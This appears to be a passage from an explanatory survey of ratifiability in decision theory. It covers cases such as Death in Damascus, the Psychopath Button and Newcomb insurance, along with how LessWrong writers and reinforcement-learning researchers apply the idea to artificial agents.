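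Randomising is a more direct way to reach an equilibrium. A mixed act, such as tossing a coin to decide, is often ratifiable in game theory. It also helps in Death in Damascus if Death can't predict the coin, since it gives you an even chance of survival. But Joyce shows that it doesn't help in Murder Lesion. If the coin has no connection with the lesion, deciding to toss it leaves the probability of the lesion at 0.3. Shooting is then worth 4, refraining 0 and the coin toss 2, so shooting is better than tossing the coin.

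In Huttegger's model, as followers of EDT deliberate, the correlation between act and state gradually disappears, which leads them to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Khan applies the model to a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Let a be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if you stay, and b the probability that he is there if you flee. Then V(stay) is 10a and V(flee) is 9 − 10b, so staying is better whenever a + b is more than 0.9. As the correlation weakens, a and b move towards each other. If they meet in the middle, which Khan considers the most plausible assumption, their sum stays the same, so you end up certain to stay if it began above 0.9 and certain to flee if it began below. If Death is equally good at predicting both choices,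 the sum is 1 and you stay, as a follower of EDT would have done without deliberation.

In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, EDT's answer depends on the difference between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing, and this difference shrinks to zero whatever the starting point. In Khan's version of Death in Damascus, a causal deliberator ends up slightly less than 50% likely to flee. Huttegger's evidential deliberator reaches the same probability only if her probabilities change at exactly the right relative speeds or she starts with that answer. Khan finds this way of reconciling the two forced.

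### Punished indecision

Schwarz once thought that equilibria could rescue ratificationism. If states of indecision count as options, the decision problem with the two boxes has a second ratifiable solution, in which you are undecided between them but lean heavily towards the white one. Indecision is usually valued as an average of the options involved, which makes this state worth about $999, far more than the cent.

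He explains what goes wrong in a later post. Suppose Death can foresee both your decisions and how your indecision will resolve. Dying has a utility of −10 and surviving 0. If you are evenly undecided between Damascus and Aleppo, your options have an average expected utility of −5, but you are certain to die, so your state is worth −10. Since you don't know where Death is waiting, a firm decision for either city now seems to offer an even chance of survival. Both decisions look better than indecision, but neither is ratifiable, and the problem has no equilibrium.

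Now suppose Death always foresees the outcome of indecision but foresees firm decisions only 60% of the time. It seems obvious that you should pick a city, since that gives you a 40% chance of survival instead of none. Once you pick, you will think the other city would have given you a 60% chance, but you would have thought the same about this city if you had picked the other.

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that a fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium in your probabilities. If indecision is an option worth −10 wherever Death is waiting, the equilibrium gives it probability zero and each city one half. But someone who gives each city one half is undecided, so the theory would both require indecision and forbid it. Gallow concludes that defenders of equilibrium should not count indecision as an option. Schwarz agrees, but replies that anyone who offers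 indecision as a solution must still consider its bad effects. Treating indecision as only uncertainty about what you will do doesn't avoid the problem, since Death's sister might strike down anyone who ends up uncertain.

The equilibrium approach therefore works only when being undecided carries no special penalty. In other cases, Schwarz is unsure whether every choice is irrational, decision theory gives no guidance, it is indeterminate which choices are permissible, or you need a backup rule. Of these, only a backup rule would recommend picking a city and taking your 40% chance.

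### Degrees of ratifiability

We might get a backup rule by treating ratifiability as a matter of degree. David Barnett defended this idea in *Graded Ratifiability* (2022), arguing that one unratifiable act can be preferable to another. A simple measure is how far an act falls short of its best alternative, supposing you choose that act. If choosing to press the button would make Paul 95% sure that he is a psychopath, pressing falls 85 short of doing nothing, while doing nothing can never fall more than 10 short of pressing. He should therefore do nothing, and we can explain why without appealing to EDT.

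In Murder Lesion, however, shooting falls 5 short of refraining on Joyce's numbers, while refraining falls 7.5 short of shooting, so the same measure favours shooting, contrary to Egan's verdict. Someone who accepts degrees of ratifiability must either find another measure or reject Egan's intuition about this case. Rejecting the intuition is not absurd, because the two cases are less alike than they seem. Paul risks a disaster for a modest benefit, whereas the best and worst outcomes of shooting are equally far from 0.

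Gallow defends a related view, on which you should choose the option that gives you the best news about how much your choice improves things. He applies it to a case of Schwarz's in which a god, Dionysos, predicts whether you will go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, even if you are undecided. Another god is waiting in Homs to torture you. If Dionysos expects you in Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet you there, which is mildly unpleasant. If he expects you in Homs, he will release a deadly gas in the other two cities.

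| | He expects Aleppo | He expects Damascus | He expects Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable choice, but it seems crazy to go there. Schwarz points out that you could defend going there as two-boxers defend their choice, by saying that Dionysos has already predicted that you are rational and prepared the gas, so you can only make the best of the situation. But taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor did, whereas Homs is better only if Dionysos already expects you there. On Gallow's view, you should go to Aleppo or Damascus, because if you go to Aleppo, you expect to be 9 better off than in Homs, while if you go to Homs, you expect to be only 5 better off than in Aleppo. If the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, the 5 would become 10, and on Gallow's view you should go to Homs.

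### Does two-boxing commit you to pressing the button?

All these repairs assume that Egan's intuition about the Psychopath Button deserves respect. In *Push the Button*, Ahmed (2012) argues that it doesn't, because anyone who follows it will have cyclic preferences. Paul's button is button A. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it costs a small fee and is no evidence that you are one. With a fee of 1, the payoffs are as follows.

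| | You are a psychopath | You are not |
|---|---|---|
| Press A | −90 | 10 |
| Press B | −91 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If Paul is confident that he isn't a psychopath, he should press B rather than do nothing. If he has to press one of the buttons, he faces a kind of Newcomb problem, and a two-boxer should press A, which is better than B by 1 in either state. If preference is transitive, A is therefore better than doing nothing, and Paul should press it. Ahmed concludes that CDT survives Egan's objection. *Smokers and psychos* likewise argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases.

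Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, accepts the link but reverses the argument. He says that pressing A is irrational, so two-boxing must be irrational too. He points out that a two-boxer can say in advance that she will get more than she would by taking one box, whatever the predictor did. Paul can't say the same about pressing the button, since if he is a psychopath he would be better off leaving it alone. But this difference gives a two-boxer a reason to doubt the link, because Paul lacks the kind of reason she has for taking both boxes.

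Schwarz explains that the link might fail because your beliefs about yourself depend on which options you have. When you must press A or B, you expect to press A, become confident that you are a psychopath and expect a value of about −90. When you can do nothing, you end up only 10% likely to press A, and pressing is worth 0. You preferred B to doing nothing when you thought you were probably not a psychopath, so you can't combine that preference with one you would hold under different beliefs. For any fixed set of beliefs, CDT's ranking is still transitive. If all three options are available, Schwarz's equilibrium is the same as Paul's, with 90% for doing nothing and 10% for A.

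This seems a good answer to Ahmed, but it means giving up a principle Noonan relies on, which is that removing an inferior option can't make a remaining option worse. The principle is plausible when the options give you no information about yourself. But in the cases at issue here, removing an option changes what you expect to do, and so what you should believe about the consequences.

### Newcomb insurance

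In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed used another unstable case against CDT, called Newcomb insurance. You take either an opaque box alone or both it and an empty box. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take one box and nothing otherwise. You then have to bet on whether the prediction was right. If you bet that it was right, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that it was wrong, you win $75 or lose $25. The predictor is more than 75% accurate.

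| | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet right | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Under both EDT and CDT, you should bet that the predictor was right once you have chosen your boxes. But each plan that ends with this bet pays $50 less than one of the other plans, whatever the prediction was. Two-boxers often tell one-boxers that they could have done better, and Ahmed argues that one can say the same to a follower of CDT.

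Neal replies that Ahmed overlooked the instability. The two undominated plans both end with betting that the predictor was wrong, and leaning towards either makes the other look better. Neal imagines that you indicate your choice with a switch, which you can flip until a timer stops at a moment you can't foresee. You keep flipping it, so your final choice is in effect random. You are indifferent between the plans only when you think each prediction equally likely, and if your choice is independent of the prediction, the predictor is then right only half the time, not the 75% the problem requires. Neal concludes that no realistic version of the problem can exist, because a predictor could foresee the result of so much wavering only by simulating your thoughts in detail.

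If the predictor did simulate them, Neal thinks the simulation would be conscious and you could not tell whether you were the simulation or the original. Your choice might then cause the prediction. The only ratifiable plan is to take one box and bet that the predictor was right, which is worth nearly $125 and is also what EDT recommends. Neal doubts that even this version is possible, since the smallest inaccuracy in the simulation could change the course of your wavering.

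He leaves open whether the argument extends to other unstable problems. If it does, the argument would count against Schwarz's Death, who has to foresee how indecision will end. But this would not trouble Schwarz much, since he wants decision theory to guide an ideal agent in as many cases as possible, including fantastic ones.

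## How do LessWrong writers and learning theorists use ratifiability?

Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, came to ratifiability by asking how to build an ideal agent, which might know itself better than people know themselves. Benya Fallenstein pointed out that an AI that knows its own utility function, the numerical measure of its preferences, automatically has a tickle defence, because it already knows whether it likes smoking.

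### Where self-knowledge runs out

This defence doesn't help when the evidence comes from a predictor. Fallenstein described a case of this kind, and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that proposes an alternative to both EDT and CDT, has a version with termites. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes to you only if either there are no termites and you will pay $1,000 on getting the letter, or there are termites and you won't pay. You have just received the letter, which explains all this.

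If you pay, you can infer that there are no termites, so V(pay) is −1,000. If you refuse, you can infer that there are, so V(refuse) is −1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, even if you know your own desires, although paying won't remove any termites. Jeffrey's condition does give the causal answer, because refusing is the only ratifiable act. If you suppose that you pay, you believe the house is sound and would rather have kept your $1,000. If you suppose that you refuse, you believe the house is infested, and paying would only add to the loss.

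An EDT agent that could predict its own decision might also avoid paying, because refusing would no longer change its beliefs about the termites. But some proposed designs deliberately prevent such predictions with a "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't do something immediately does it. The rule stops the agent from rejecting an act merely because it has proved that it won't perform it. It also keeps the agent from being sure that it will pay, so refusing would still be evidence of termites, and the agent pays.

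### Demski's rediscovery

Abram Demski arrived at ratifiability through his example of robots that can't introspect. Half of the robots love smoking and gain 10 from it, while the rest lose 1. A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not, and each robot values its own destruction at −100. The robots use their utility functions to evaluate acts but have no beliefs about which function they have. On rare occasions they choose an act at random, so no act has probability zero.

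Under EDT, the smoke-lovers hardly ever smoke, only about one and a half times as often as the other robots do in their random trials. At that rate, smoking raises a robot's probability of being a smoke-lover from 50% to 60%, and the extra expected loss of 10 cancels the pleasure of smoking. Under CDT, smoke-lovers should smoke, since the hunter will come for them whether or not they smoke.

Demski took this as a point in favour of CDT until Johannes Treutlein objected with a variant. In it the robots don't mind being destroyed, but smoking makes them very ill unless the hunter gets to them first. A smoke-lover then calculates with these values:

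| | It is a smoke-lover | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 | −90 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

If the robot thinks it is equally likely to be either type, smoking has a causal expected utility of −40, so under CDT it should refrain. But EDT takes into account that choosing to smoke would show that the robot is a smoke-lover and would gain 10, since the other robots never have a reason to smoke. Another commenter defended CDT by comparing the robot to someone who finds a magic sword that torments evil people. If she can't tell whether she is evil, she seems right to leave the sword alone.

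Demski was persuaded that EDT mistakes evidence for influence, and that CDT avoids this mistake but ignores the evidence too. To avoid both problems, he proposed a rule that the chosen act must be causally best according to the beliefs you have after conditioning on choosing it. He had been thinking about correlated equilibria, the concept Aumann used, and later realised that his rule was Skyrms's form of the ratifiability condition.

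In the original example, smoke-lovers who follow the rule smoke. In Treutlein's variant, both acts are ratifiable, and Demski found that choosing between them by expected value can bring back EDT's error. Suppose that smoke-lovers also hate being smoke-lovers, which lowers their utility by 1,000. Smoking would make a robot certain that it is a smoke-lover, so V(smoke) is −990. Refraining leaves the probability at 50%, so V(refrain) is −500. The robot would refrain only to avoid learning that it is a smoke-lover. Jeffrey's own procedure has this problem, because its second step picks the ratifiable act with the highest V. Demski considered using CDT for that step, but CDT requires a set of beliefs and each ratifiable act comes with its own, and he found no good answer.

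### Random exploration and the Law of Logical Causality

Demski then applied the same self-knowledge to EDT, considering an agent that knows its own policy, meaning the probability with which it will perform each act, and occasionally explores by acting at random. It doesn't know only how its random choices will turn out. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy with different random numbers, it knows the copy's policy, so its own act gives it no evidence about the copy's act, and it defects. It also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can't foresee its random numbers.

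Random exploration here can come between the decision and the act, as strokes and secret drugs could in Jeffrey's examples. Demski's exception also matches van Fraassen's. If the predictor can foresee the random numbers, the act is still evidence about the prediction, and EDT and CDT disagree again.

For such cases, Demski proposed a Law of Logical Causality. Under this law, an agent must treat an event as an effect of its own act if learning of the event would change the probability it gives to that act. A perfect prediction would then count as an effect of the agent's choice, and CDT would recommend one box, as EDT does. A lesion that works through the agent's motives would not count as an effect, because an agent that knows its own decision learns nothing more about that decision from the lesion. Demski called the argument far from watertight.

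The Troll Bridge problem, which *Troll Bridge* credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat, casts doubt on the law. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and wading through the stream is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, making crossing worth −10. In one version, an EDT agent is certain of everything it can prove. If it assigns probability zero to crossing, its chicken rule makes it cross, which the troll counts as a dumb reason. Otherwise it crosses only if crossing has the higher expected value. The agent can reason as follows.

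1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, and that the agent crosses.
2. Given the proof, it valued crossing at −10, so it can't have crossed because that looked better. It must have followed the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing really does lead to one.
4. By Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" can prove the claim itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion.

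The agent never crosses, even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion and has almost no chance of following the chicken rule. It reasons as if crossing could make its own logic inconsistent. This reasoning seems correct under Demski's law, because whether the logic is consistent affects how likely the agent is to cross. When a commenter raised the case, Demski agreed that the law seems to fail there, and suspected that Troll Bridge is outside the range of problems for which he could justify the law.

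In a later essay, Demski asked whether we can consistently place an agent in a given decision problem. An agent who knows she follows CDT will expect to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. If everyone else follows CDT too, they will all smoke, and smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. If they don't, the correlation may not apply to her. Demski thinks it unfair to fault a decision theory for a choice based on false beliefs about the problem. Lewis wanted advice for people who don't know themselves well, but someone designing an agent has no reason to build in that ignorance. Demski grants that real agents can be badly mistaken, but he expects them to learn about their own behaviour over time.

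### Choosing the output of a procedure

The same essay defends updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends following the policy that looked best before you made any observations. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and you can see that the large one is empty. The predictor fills the large box only for people who would leave the small one even after seeing the large one empty. EDT and CDT recommend taking the small box, since its $1,000 is all you can still get. UDT recommends leaving it, because people with that policy usually find $1,000,000 in the large box.

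Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, is a related theory. You choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives its formula, which in the notation used so far is

U_FDT(A) = Σ P(K | do(procedure outputs A)) · v(A & K)

Here "do" means imagining a change to the procedure's output and everything that depends on it, while leaving the rest of the world alone. A reliable prediction depends on the output, even though your act doesn't cause the prediction. So in Newcomb's problem, each option has the same value as under EDT, and FDT recommends taking one box. Taking one box isn't ratifiable, because the test for ratifiability holds the prediction fixed, whereas FDT lets it change with each option.

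FDT differs from EDT when something is correlated with your choice but doesn't depend on your decision procedure. Whether there are termites doesn't depend on what you decide, so FDT recommends ignoring the letter. If a predictor looks only at eye colour, FDT recommends taking both boxes, even if 99% of people with your eye colour do the same.

In the paper's version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth $1,000, fleeing costs $1 and Death always predicts your choice correctly. FDT tells you to stay, since you will die in either city and staying saves the dollar. In Joyce's equilibrium you are 49.95% likely to flee, so you have nearly an even chance of paying $1 to die in Aleppo. The paper adds a case of Ahmed's in which you can buy, for $1, a coin whose toss Death can't predict. Tossing the coin has an expected value of $499 wherever Death is waiting. But whatever you believe about where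 he is, going straight to one of the cities has a causal expected utility of at least $500, so buying the coin is never ratifiable. FDT still recommends buying it, since it gives you an even chance of survival instead of none.

Under FDT, Paul never presses the psychopath button, whereas Schwarz's equilibrium leaves him 10% likely to press it. The paper argues that being a psychopath is partly a matter of being disposed to make such choices, so if Paul's decision procedure led him to press, he would be one. It adds that FDT needs no "complex and laborious ratification procedures" to reach this verdict. The paper treats Murder Lesion differently, because a lesion can't change the output of a mathematical function. In the version the paper works through, the lesion makes some people shoot or refrain regardless of what they conclude. For everyone else, the conclusion is no evidence about the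 lesion, and FDT recommends shooting. The verdict about Paul therefore depends on the paper's account of psychopathy. If psychopathy also bypassed reasoning, FDT would tell Paul to press whenever he thought it unlikely enough that he was a psychopath.

LessWrong commenters had similar doubts about the example. One asked how psychopathy is supposed to lead people to press the button. If it damages their reasoning, it may be pointless to ask what they should conclude, and if it doesn't, a decision reached by reasoning may not be evidence of psychopathy. Another commenter in effect gave a tickle defence of CDT, suggesting that Paul first imagine a version of the button that spares whoever presses it. If he is sure he would press that one, he already has evidence that he is a psychopath, and under CDT he should not press the real one.

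FDT's supporters say that its followers do better, but Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this depends on the comparison. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. FDT tells you to refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect a refusal. But you are already being blackmailed, and a follower of CDT in your position pays and avoids ruin. FDT may be a good choice for an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime, but Schwarz doesn't think this makes refusal rational. The engineer could also build a follower of CDT who cares about revenge, and blackmailers would avoid that agent too.

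His other objection is that the formula can require you to suppose a mathematical falsehood. If your procedure in fact outputs "two boxes", then supposing that it outputs "one box" leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. *Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts that FDT needs a theory of such suppositions and doesn't have one. Ratifiability needs only ordinary conditional probabilities and a distinction between what you can and can't influence. This is an advantage, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks you should take one box.

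### What learning agents converge to

Learning theorists ask what an agent will end up doing if it learns from experience. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied agents that estimate the average reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. Such agents normally learn the best policy when rewards depend only on what they do. But rewards may also depend on the policy itself. For example, if other drivers know that a self-driving car is always cautious, they may cut in front of it more often.

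In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but can't foresee its individual random choices. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, and the second box always adds 5. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5, so the policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

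| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But in every row two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, so the agent learns to two-box more often, even though this reduces what both acts earn. If its policy converges, it will always take both boxes and earn 5.

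Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if it uses only acts that have the highest expected reward given that policy. The policy corresponds to Jeffrey's decision, and the act chosen from it to his act. They proved that if an agent's reward estimates become accurate and it eventually chooses only the acts with the highest estimates, its policy can converge only to a strongly ratifiable one. If it settled on any other policy, it would eventually estimate a higher reward for another act than for one it was using, and it would change its policy.

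Accurate estimates usually require the agent to keep trying every act. If it stops exploring, it may settle on one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing earns more. The result also depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the predictor could foresee each individual choice, one-boxing would earn more on average and an ordinary learner would discover this. Demski made the same distinction for EDT agents that explore at random.

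A strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions between situations change continuously with the policy. For each policy, consider the set of policies that use only the acts that are best given it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one policy belongs to its own set, which makes it ratifiable. Without continuity, there may be no such policy. Suppose Death waits in Damascus if you are at least 50% likely to stay there, and in Aleppo otherwise. Whatever your policy, one city is certainly safe, and you would do better to go there every time.

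Even when a ratifiable policy exists, the agent may never reach it. In the continuous version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A common type of learner always picks the act that currently looks best, apart from rare exploration, so it can't settle on an even mixture and its policy never converges. Learners that give higher probabilities to acts that look better often do find such mixtures in experiments. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which even these learners almost surely never converge. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and when a learner gets near it, what it learns moves its policy further away.

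### Evaluating whole policies

All of these agents assign values to single acts. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent that evaluates whole policies by their worst-case expected reward. In their Newcomb problem, the opaque box may hold $10 and the other holds $1. The agent takes only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is the best policy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent knows the rewards and the predictor's accuracy from the start and so has nothing to learn. It one-boxes because it accounts for how the prediction varies with its policy.

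*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes learners that predict their own acts as well as their observations. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents, so it can cooperate with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. If its initial hypotheses include the truth, its behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which its policy is best given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its acts correlate with those of others. Demski's agent also predicts itself but defects against its copy, seemingly because it already knows its policy, whereas these learners are still uncertain about themselves, so their choices can provide evidence.

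A condition much like ratifiability is also useful in computation. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies agents that may face the same choice several times without remembering it. It is computationally hard even to tell whether a strategy with a given value exists, so the paper considers "CDT equilibria", strategies from which the agent can't gain by deviating once, assuming it follows the strategy everywhere else. As in Skyrms's test, the agent holds its own strategy fixed while comparing acts. Standard optimisation algorithms are well suited to finding these equilibria, though an equilibrium need not be the best strategy.
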